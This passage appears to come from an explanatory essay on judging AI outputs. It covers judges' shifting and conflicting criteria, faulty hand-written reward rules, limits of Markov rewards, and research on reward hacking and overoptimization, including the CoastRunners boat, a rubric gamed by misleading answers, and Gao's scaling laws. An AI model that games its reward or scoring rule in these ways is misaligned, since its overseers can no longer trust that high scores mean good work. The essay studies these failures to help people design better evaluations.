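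People wrote about as many criteria after reading the answers as before, and some of the later ones corrected mistakes. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian, who also had a rule against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, added a rule against both. The dietitian seems to have objected to fashionable diets all along and to have listed more examples as models suggested them.

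Other criteria described what the answers already contained. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added that an answer should state "right away" whether a food is ideal. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or clarity. Afterwards they averaged 1.4 criteria on layout and 4.2 on clarity. Experts, lay people and language models all added criteria for the same features, the ones they had just seen.

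Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this change in criteria is drift or overfitting, which means fitting a rule so closely to the cases at hand that it works badly on new ones. They suggest that people who see the same evidence tend to revise their beliefs in the same direction. This would explain why the criteria converged, but it wouldn't show whether the revised criteria are better. A dietitian surely wants patients to understand the advice, and may never have thought to write that down. But before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions, and afterwards they added only 0.6. They hadn't necessarily dropped the earlier ones, but reading the answers may have narrowed what they were thinking about.

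The later criteria may be overfitted, because the answers that shaped them came from the kind of system they are meant to judge. One could test for this by applying each person's earlier and later criteria to new answers from a different model and checking which set better predicts that person's verdicts. Szymanski and colleagues did not do this.

People with an unfinished standard have to write, grade and revise repeatedly. The instructors in Tang's experiment did this without being told to. They applied a criterion to new student programs, inspected the results and then changed the criterion. When a criterion was faulty, they corrected it accurately 77% of the time, compared with 32% in the baseline system. Each time the standard changes, the earlier grades may be out of date, and a program trained on all the grades learns a mixture of old and new standards. Shankar and colleagues add that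 changing the model can make the standard drift again, because the new model produces different answers.

The studies contain conflicting advice about whether to read answers before writing criteria. One of Shankar's participants thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 answers before choosing criteria. Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write their criteria before seeing any answers, while their professional knowledge is still foremost in their minds. It seems sensible to write a list first, revise it after reading answers, and keep the original. If a criterion is missing from the final list, it is worth checking why, because the judge may have dropped it for a good reason or may only have got used to answers that ignore it.

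### Standards that differ between judges

All nine participants in Shankar's study had a criterion against hashtags in the answers, and they appeared to agree until they saw tweets that contained tags such as #Nike. One participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades. A more careful wording could satisfy either participant, but not both. Both would readily have accepted the same written criterion, and only a concrete case showed that they meant different things by it.

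The groups in Szymanski's study differed more widely. A dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar. Lay people wanted to see every ingredient, stay within a budget and get the advice in plain language with clear headings. The language models' criteria sometimes directly contradicted the experts'. One model's criteria required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index (a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar), but a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criteria called for a breakdown of the later steps.

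Differences between lists of criteria don't show how often people would disagree about a particular answer. A patient who never mentions sugar limits might accept them at once if someone suggested them. Better evidence comes from actual verdicts. Wen's judges disagreed about the same programs, and Ought's judges disagreed about the same steps. Software maintainers don't always accept code already known to be good. People also disagree with themselves, as Shankar's participants did when they changed their earlier grades.

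Some of this disagreement is error. A tired judge misses a mistake that a fresh one catches, and collecting several verdicts usually helps. Shankar and colleagues suggest majority voting to reduce such errors. But voting can't settle a disagreement between people who want different things. If five of nine judges want Nike listed and four want it left out, the majority gives a clear rule that nearly half of the judges reject. Adding more judges would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

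Somebody then has to decide whose judgement counts, and more study of the judges won't settle that. Sometimes the judging can be divided. Szymanski and colleagues propose that experts set the criteria that depend on professional knowledge, lay users cover whether people can understand and use the answer, and language models supply routine checks. This is reasonable when the groups care about different parts of an answer, because a patient can have both the dietitian's sugar limit and a clear layout. It doesn't help in the Nike case, where two people with similar expertise want opposite things from the same line.

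It can be hard to tell from a single episode which of these problems a judge has. Shankar and colleagues also count the hashtag case as drift, because the participant who wanted Nike left out arrived at that reading only after grading several answers. But the participant may equally have held that view from the start and never needed to state it. To separate the possibilities, several people could grade the same answers twice, some weeks apart, with many other answers in between. A person with a tacit standard should give the same verdicts both times. Someone whose standard is still forming should change their verdicts in a consistent direction, such as growing more lenient about proper nouns. If people want different things, each person's verdicts should stay the same but differ from other people's. A company that collects one verdict per answer, from whichever judge is free, cannot make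 these comparisons.

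## How good are scoring rules that experts write by hand?

An expert who knows what a good answer must contain seems well placed to write a scoring rule. Suppose a doctor writes one for the question "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely. A good answer therefore advises against ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol and tells the reader to check with a pharmacist.

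### Repairing one rule

The doctor's first rule awards up to five points: one for staying under 100 words, one each for mentioning bleeding, paracetamol and a pharmacist, and one for citing a source. A search that tries enough candidates will eventually produce this answer, which scores all five points: "Yes. Ibuprofen doesn't cause bleeding and works better than paracetamol, so there's no need to ask a pharmacist. Source: NHS."

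The doctor wanted facts, but the rule only checks for words. (ROUGE, a common metric for summaries, also counts the words a summary shares with a reference version.) So the doctor now gives the three middle points only for specific statements: ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, paracetamol is usually safer, and the reader should ask a pharmacist first. A program also confirms that the source exists and covers both drugs. The next bad answer also scores five. It makes all three statements and cites a real page, but adds, "These warnings are for people who take ibuprofen every day, so two tablets tonight will do no harm."

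For the second repair, the doctor lists phrases such as "safe", "fine" and "no harm", and takes off five points if any of them appears. The search then finds "Most people on warfarin take it anyway," which contains none of these phrases. A correct answer that begins "It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin" loses five points because it contains "safe".

Each repair blocks the bad answers that the doctor has seen or can imagine, while the search can try thousands of others. The rule can also fail when the question changes. Suppose the reader adds that the headache began after a fall. Someone on warfarin who has hit their head may be bleeding inside the skull and needs to go to hospital, so an answer that was right before is now dangerous, but the rule still gives it full marks.

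In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known early case of training a system on a game's own score. The game was CoastRunners, a boat race in which players score by hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score reflected the aim of finishing the race, but the trained boat went round in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again.

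DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a failure of *reward shaping*, giving points for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Shaping helps a search that would otherwise wander on one of Minsky's plateaus, but it can change which behaviour scores best. A safe way to shape the reward is to give the boat points for moving forward along the course and take away the same number for moving back, so that a full circle earns nothing.

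### Rules for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked how common such faults are in published work. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in depth. Only one of the ten fully described its reinforcement-learning problem, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details.

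At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Some of their rules rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, although a driver should change lanes to get away from a swerving car. Eight of the 13 papers were studied in depth, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true goal.

Knox and colleagues then compared a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rules, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine. It is easy to write such a rule by accident. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and loses three for a crash. On a ten-kilometre trip, crashing halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, and staying parked scores 0.

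Raising the penalty to 50 points corrects this comparison, but it still sets a very low standard of safety. A car that crashes once every 60 kilometres earns 60 points and loses 50, so it beats a parked car, and the break-even point is one crash every 50 kilometres. Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even distance for each of the nine rules and compared it with crash rates for American drivers. None of the rules required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest rule, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimated such a teenager would and still outscore a parked car.

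The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, the gap would still be enormous. One of the nine rules was also for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. A better defence of the designers is that a heavy penalty can stop a car from learning at all, because an untrained car crashes so often that it scores best by staying parked. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a car that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value.

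These were research prototypes, and the reviewers found no blatantly catastrophic behaviour in the trained cars. They suspect designers had caught the worst problems by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the rule until they were satisfied. This removes faults that show up in testing, but it does not make the rule a correct statement of good driving. Knox and colleagues list eight things that such a statement should cover, including the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. There are also theorems on how much damage leaving out just one can do.

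### Thirty experts and a rule made of four numbers

Good driving is hard to define, so some of these faults may come from the task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested experts on a task with an exact and very simple definition. They recruited 30 people from four American research universities, all with experience of reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to write a reward function and choose a learning method.

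The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature has 200 steps, and its goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A perfect set of numbers follows from the task's definition, and every available learning method could learn from it. That set is shown below with the numbers that one participant submitted.

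| State of the creature | The task's own rule | One participant's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and quenching thirst matters more than eating. But under this rule, a creature scores best by drinking forever and never eating. Staying by the water earns it 0.3 points per step, or up to 60 points in 200 steps. If it sets out for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point for every step of the walk back.

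Of the 30 submitted rules, 16 (53%) failed, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, the behaviour that scored highest under the rule did worse at the actual task than the best possible behaviour. Twenty-five of the rules worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud, and 83% chose numbers by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that points add up over time, so that a mildly good state can be worth more than the goal if the creature can stay in it. One participant warned that a creature rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But Booth and colleagues report that this participant's rule gives 0.5 for that state, and that it failed when the food and water were far apart.

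These participants had the standard in front of them, unlike the people in the previous section, who could not state theirs or had not finished forming it. The points they assigned still failed to capture it. All but one of them shaped the reward, although they did not need to.

Booth and colleagues also report a problem they call overfitting. They studied 22 participants who had tried several rules and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Retraining the creature with standard learning methods showed that 15 of the 22 had discarded a rule that did much better than the one they submitted. In one case, the discarded rule scored 138,092 over all of training, and the submitted rule scored 1,031. The participants had chosen their own learning methods, and the submitted rules may have suited those, so they didn't necessarily make a mistake. But a rule that works well with one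 learning method may fail with another. In a separate comparison of 5,196 rules, changing a single setting of the learning method produced an almost unrelated ranking, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

An hour is not long, and a designer who watched the creature drink for 200 steps would probably notice. The study also covers a single toy problem. But few real tasks come with a perfect rule, and experts do work by trial and error. In a separate survey by the same team, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it to design their most recent reward function.

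Experts with more time also leave gaps in their scoring rules. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, includes hand-written rewards that other researchers use as a benchmark. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used language models to write and revise the rewards for training, then measured the results with hand-written rewards such as HumanoidBench's. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the hand-written reward for walking or crawling, and raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training was to blame, the team wrote simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well.

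The only two raters were members of the team, and a designer who just wants the robot to cover ground may not care how it looks. But in another task in the same study, a robot has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the hand-written reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Tasks that no rule of the usual form can express

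A designer who avoided all these mistakes could still fail, because no reward function of the standard kind exists for some tasks. In reinforcement learning, a reward function usually gives points at each step according to the current situation and the action taken, regardless of what happened earlier. Researchers call this a Markov reward, and the system is trained to maximise its total points.

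The smallest interesting example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) has two situations with two possible actions in each. A similar problem arises with spelling in a text of two paragraphs, each of which can use British or American spelling. Either is acceptable as long as both paragraphs match. We want to score each paragraph separately so that both consistent texts get more points than either mixed one.

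Suppose each consistent text scores 10. The points for British spelling in the two paragraphs then add up to 10, as do the points for American spelling, so the four numbers total 20. The two mixed texts use the same four numbers between them, so their scores also total 20, and at least one must score 10 or more. Unequal scores for the consistent texts don't help, because the mixed texts always have the same average as the consistent ones.

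Abel and colleagues proved that such cases exist whether we describe a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of the sequences of events they produce. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction but must then keep to it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds the example of rock, paper, scissors. No Markov reward makes choosing each move with equal probability the only best policy, because if that policy achieves the highest possible score, always playing rock must achieve it too.

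The spelling problem disappears if the rule can compare the second paragraph with the first, so the theorem is much less of an obstacle to a rule that gives a finished essay a single score. It matters most when training needs points awarded before the essay is finished. Abel and colleagues left out rules with a memory partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from them becomes hard. Other ways of stating a goal also have gaps, and *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a logical formula such as "eventually reach the exit". In a world without chance, the formula cannot rank three behaviours from best to worst, because each fixed behaviour either satisfies it or doesn't.

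Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding rewards in any finite, fully described environment. It takes a list of acceptable behaviours and either finds a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. To apply it to the warfarin question, someone would first have to say which answers are acceptable, which is the problem the doctor started with.

### A rule that is faithful to a false belief

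A scoring rule can also fail because its designer is wrong about the world. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the robot can do nothing more in either. The supervisor wants the safe state but has confused the switches, so she rewards pressing the wrong one. Her rule would work perfectly if she were right about the switches, but it actually leads the robot to the unsafe state.

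Correcting the rule doesn't satisfy her either, because she thinks a reward that would bring the real robot to safety rewards the unsafe switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function for a method to discover. Her expectation that the robot will end up safe stays the same in both worlds.

The proof depends on the robot being unable to act after it reaches an end state, which means the supervisor can give points only for the switches. If she could reward arriving safely, her confusion about the switches would not matter. This supports the old textbook advice, which Knox and colleagues repeat, to reward the outcome and not the method. But designers often cannot observe the outcome. A rule for medical answers can score the text, but not whether the patient bleeds a week later. A doctor who wrongly believed that ibuprofen is harmless with warfarin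 if taken after a meal would write a rule that gives points for "take it with food", and the rule would reward bad advice.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer wrote it with certain situations in mind, so the machine should be cautious in others, such as unfamiliar terrain. Booth and colleagues say their results support this view, because many of their participants' rules worked in one layout and failed in another. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that the method looks for one reward that fits both the imagined and the real environment, and the switches show that there may be none. Both can be right, because caution in new situations helps a designer who forgot about opposite corners but not one who was mistaken about the situation she did consider.

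An expert could try to write down all her expectations, but there may be too many to list. She would also leave out anything she believed impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

### Deriving a rule from a task described in words

A more careful procedure might prevent some of these faults. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) sets out one for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. The designer starts from an ordinary description of the task, lists objectives, and keeps asking why each one matters until the answer is a fundamental objective. For example, a driver wants to avoid traffic to save time. The designer then finds a measurable quantity for each fundamental objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds, and removes redundant quantities.

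The last step is to decide how much weight each quantity gets. A program generates pairs of outcomes, and a person picks the better one in each pair. If the person prefers a 20-minute trip costing $4 to a 30-minute trip costing $1, then saving ten minutes is worth more than $3 to them, so a minute is worth more than 30 cents. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the program selects the next pair to rule out as many of the rest as it can.

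This removes some of the guesswork from trial and error, and asking why an objective matters should discourage designers from awarding points for staying in the middle of the lane. The hard part becomes choosing what to measure. Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has a measurable stand-in. In their driving example, the stand-in for avoiding collisions is peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Both are much higher when a car makes an emergency stop to save a cyclist than when it rolls slowly into one.

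If a person answers one of Shi and Knox's questions carelessly, or would answer it differently next week, the program may discard the right weights. No later answer will reveal the mistake, because each question concerns only the weights still under consideration. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that, for the same reason, the answers can never contradict one another. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which offers a way to check a reward function against a person's preferences, includes a similar warning that the result can mislead if the stated preferences are not the true ones. Shi and Knox report no experiment or user study, so it is not yet known whether non-experts who follow their procedure write better rules than Booth's experts did.

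### When simple formulas beat experts

The strongest evidence for hand-made rules comes from psychology, where studies have tested whether an expert or a formula better predicts outcomes, such as whether a patient will recover, from the same information. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the studies available in 1954 and concluded that they strongly favoured the formulas.

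Later reviews agreed with him. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl found across 136 studies that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the expert. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that the expert's informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of those studies. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

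The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a formula that gives every factor equal weight often predicts better than an expert. He argued that people are good at knowing which factors matter but bad at combining them. A formula also gives the same case the same score every time, which Wen's and Ought's judges did not.

If adding up a few factors outperforms an experienced clinician, the clinician's feeling that a case is special may often be wrong. Such a result is a serious challenge to the idea that expert judgement contains something too subtle for a formula. It also suggests that a short checklist is worth taking seriously when someone has six answers to rank.

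But the formulas in these studies predicted outcomes that researchers could measure independently, such as whether a patient recovered. The researchers could compare both the formula's and the expert's predictions with the actual outcomes, and correct or discard a formula that did badly. A summary or an essay has no such outcome, so the only check on a formula that scores it may be the human judgement that the formula is supposed to replace.

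The formulas also scored cases that nobody had produced or selected for their high scores. The doctor's first rule for the warfarin question might do well under the same conditions, just as correct terminology is a fairly reliable sign of understanding in students' essays. If a hundred pharmacists answered the question without knowing the rule, hardly any would mention bleeding, paracetamol and a pharmacist but still recommend ibuprofen. Such an answer becomes likely only in a search for high scores.

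## How does a small error in the rule lead to a bad answer?

A search that uses a nearly correct scoring rule may find a nearly optimal answer or a terrible one, depending on what kind of error the rule makes and how many candidates the search tries. Three small calculations illustrate this.

### Random errors

Suppose every candidate answer has a true quality, and the scoring rule adds a random error to it:

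score = quality + error

Suppose quality and error each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A typical candidate has a quality near 0, and about one in 44 has a quality above 2.

A perfect judge who picks the best of 100 candidates gets an average quality of 2.51. The rule instead picks the candidate with the highest score. Scores are √2 times as spread out as quality, so the highest of 100 averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score. The candidate the rule picks therefore has an average quality of about 1.77.

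That is a real loss, but the winner is still far better than a typical candidate, even though the errors here are as large as the differences in quality. Trying more candidates can make up the loss. With about 3,000, the noisy rule does as well as the perfect judge does with 100.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula. The share of a high score that comes from quality is the variance of quality (its standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If errors are half as large as before, that share is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. In this model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so a longer search never does harm.

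### Errors that are occasionally enormous

A normal distribution almost never produces a very large error, and an error above 6 occurs in only about one in a billion candidates. Other distributions have *heavy tails*, meaning the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. For example, each doubling of the size might only halve the chance.

Suppose the rule makes the same small errors as before, but one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a fault in the rule that adds a bonus to its score. Good and bad answers are equally likely to get a bonus. The bonuses range from a thousand points to many millions, so the gap between two of them is nearly always much larger than any difference in quality.

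If no candidate has a bonus, the search works as it did before. Otherwise the candidate with the largest bonus wins, and its expected quality is 0, the same as a random candidate's. The chance that none of 100 candidates has a bonus is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 90%, so the expected quality is 0.90 × 1.77, or about 1.60. The table gives the results for longer searches.

| Candidates | Quality with a perfect judge | Quality with small random errors | Quality with rare bonuses as well |
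|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The last column peaks at roughly 150 candidates. By 10,000, the search does no better than a random choice, although its winning score is higher than ever. Someone who tested this rule on 10 candidates would hardly notice the fault.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the rule's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the answers that pass falls back to the average as the search demands higher and higher scores. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, as with a bell curve, expected quality instead rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

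Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that a weaker one is not enough. In their example, the rule is correct on average at every level of quality and its errors follow a bell curve, but it makes errors only on mediocre answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2. An excellent answer needs a quality of 6 to score 6, which happens about once in a billion candidates. A mediocre answer with a quality of 1 needs an error of 5, which happens about once in 160. High scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre answers. (Kwa and colleagues put the winner's quality in the limit at 0. It should be 1, because the search still favours the best of the mediocre answers, but in either case quality stops improving.)

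Kwa and colleagues also checked whether two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, produce enormous scores. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked close to a bell curve. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret for the larger model, though still consistent with a light tail. A program that searched directly for high-scoring strings found only small gains. This is mildly reassuring, but the program explored a tiny part of the possible texts. The researchers also measured the scores and not the errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true quality.

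### A quality that the rule leaves out

A search can also go wrong without any randomness. Suppose an article has ten paragraphs, *a* of evidence and *b* of explanation, so *a* + *b* = 10. Its true value to readers is √*a* + √*b*, so the first paragraph of either kind adds more than the tenth. The scoring rule counts only the paragraphs of evidence.

| Evidence (*a*) | Explanation (*b*) | Score | True value |
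|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first, the search improves the article, because the article had too little evidence. After the midpoint, each new paragraph of evidence adds less value than the explanation it replaces. By *a* = 9 the article is back to its original value, and at *a* = 10 it is worse than when the search began. The score rises by the same amount at every step, so it doesn't show when the article starts to get worse.

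More evidence makes an article better if nothing else changes, so the rule is correct but incomplete. The harm comes from the ten-paragraph limit, because the search has to make room for more evidence by cutting whatever the rule doesn't count.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalised this argument. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so more of one can mean less of another. The scoring rule is fixed and counts only some of the attributes, and the score rises with each one it counts. A machine then raises the score as far as it can.

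Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, as the explanation in the article did. The second gives the two conditions under which the person ends up worse off than any given level. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last but still uses up a meaningful amount of resources. The second condition is that at least one uncounted attribute can fall low enough to bring the person below that level. The article doesn't meet this condition, because it can't have fewer than zero paragraphs of explanation, so its value never falls below 3.16.

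Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the rule counts only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.

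The theorem's weakest assumption is that every attribute competes with every other. Correcting a spelling mistake takes no space away from explanation, and cutting padding from a badly written article can make it clearer and leave room for more evidence. The theorem applies once such improvements without trade-offs have run out, and it doesn't predict how soon that will be. They probably run out in a long search, because a search that keeps raising the score will either use them early or turn to them when no other improvements are left.

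Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything that the rule doesn't count. In the article, this would block all progress, because evidence can grow only if explanation shrinks. It would also be hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to update the rule during the search. For example, an editor could reward evidence until *a* = 5 and then stop or reward something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that well-chosen updates guarantee improvement, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The person must also know which attributes matter most to her at each stage, and many of the judges described earlier could not have said which attributes mattered most to them.

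### Can any proxy be safe?

These examples suggest looking for a proxy that can't mislead a search, however long it runs. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this idea precisely by comparing a proxy with the true reward over a set of policies. The two are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the total proxy reward but lowers the total true reward. Otherwise, they are *unhackable*.

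One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1 point. Suppose the proxy used to score the robot gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, meaning that it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, though it sometimes scores them the same. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning only the attic, which is truly worth 1 point, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth 2.

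The safe version stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one plan is to always clean only the attic, and another is to always clean the kitchen and also clean the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy scores the first plan higher, at 1 point against an average of 0.9, but the second has the higher true value, at 1.9 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. If a machine can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same total. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly is presumably as hard to write as the true reward, and one that gives every policy the same total is useless.

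A simple version of the proof starts with the best and worst policies, which must be the same for both rewards if the pair is unhackable. Mixing these two policies gives a scale from 0% to 100% of the best policy, and each reward values any other policy the same as some mixture on that scale. Suppose a policy is worth as much as the 40% mixture by the true reward but the 60% mixture by the proxy. Then the 50% mixture is better than this policy by the true reward and worse by the proxy, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, the two rewards must match each policy to the same mixture.

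Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to them. For any finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. Finding it would still require knowing a lot about the true reward.

The definition counts every misranked pair, including pairs that no search would reach, so the result is less alarming than it first seems. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes. Its proxy would greatly undervalue a plan that solved climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to find such a plan while learning its task. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite a study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found actual reward hacking in five.

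*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what worries designers. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under an existing policy, and maximising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. The ten-paragraph article fits the 2024 definition well. Near *a* = 1 the score and the true value rise together, so counting evidence looks like a sensible proxy, but maximising that proxy lowers the true value from 4.00 to 3.16.

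### The rise and fall in language models

To find out how often this happens with language models, researchers would need to know the true quality of many answers, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each.

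The researchers then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate those choices. Finally, they searched for answers with high proxy scores and checked how the gold model scored them. They searched using best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself.

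They measured optimisation pressure by how far the search moved from the starting model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers and is zero if the models behave identically. For best-of-*n*, KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.

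In both kinds of search, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score generally kept going up. With *d* as the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold score *R*, measured from the starting model:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to each experiment. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. For best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. It would return to zero at *d* = 5. Halving β would double both the peak score and the *d* at which it occurs.

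Larger reward models had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough for the researchers to predict the peak for different sizes. A larger proxy therefore allowed a longer search and a better result before the decline began. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely moved the peak, but this is weak evidence because the researchers tried only those two sizes. They chose the formula for best-of-*n* using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fitted when they extended the searches to 60,000.

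Gao and his co-authors think the gold score falls mainly because a search reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping. Random error can't explain the decline, since it would make the gold score lag behind the proxy but never fall. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that error and quality are probably linked. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so independent errors should not have caused a decline, though they allow that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

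This experiment used older models, from the GPT-3 generation. Its gold model was also a language model, so the results leave out the mistakes that human judges make. Later work supports some of the findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers. A different curve fitted about as well, and correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality. Researchers have since seen quality rise and then fall in training with rubrics too.

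In the newest test, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each one on 128 new questions, with 8,192 answers per question.

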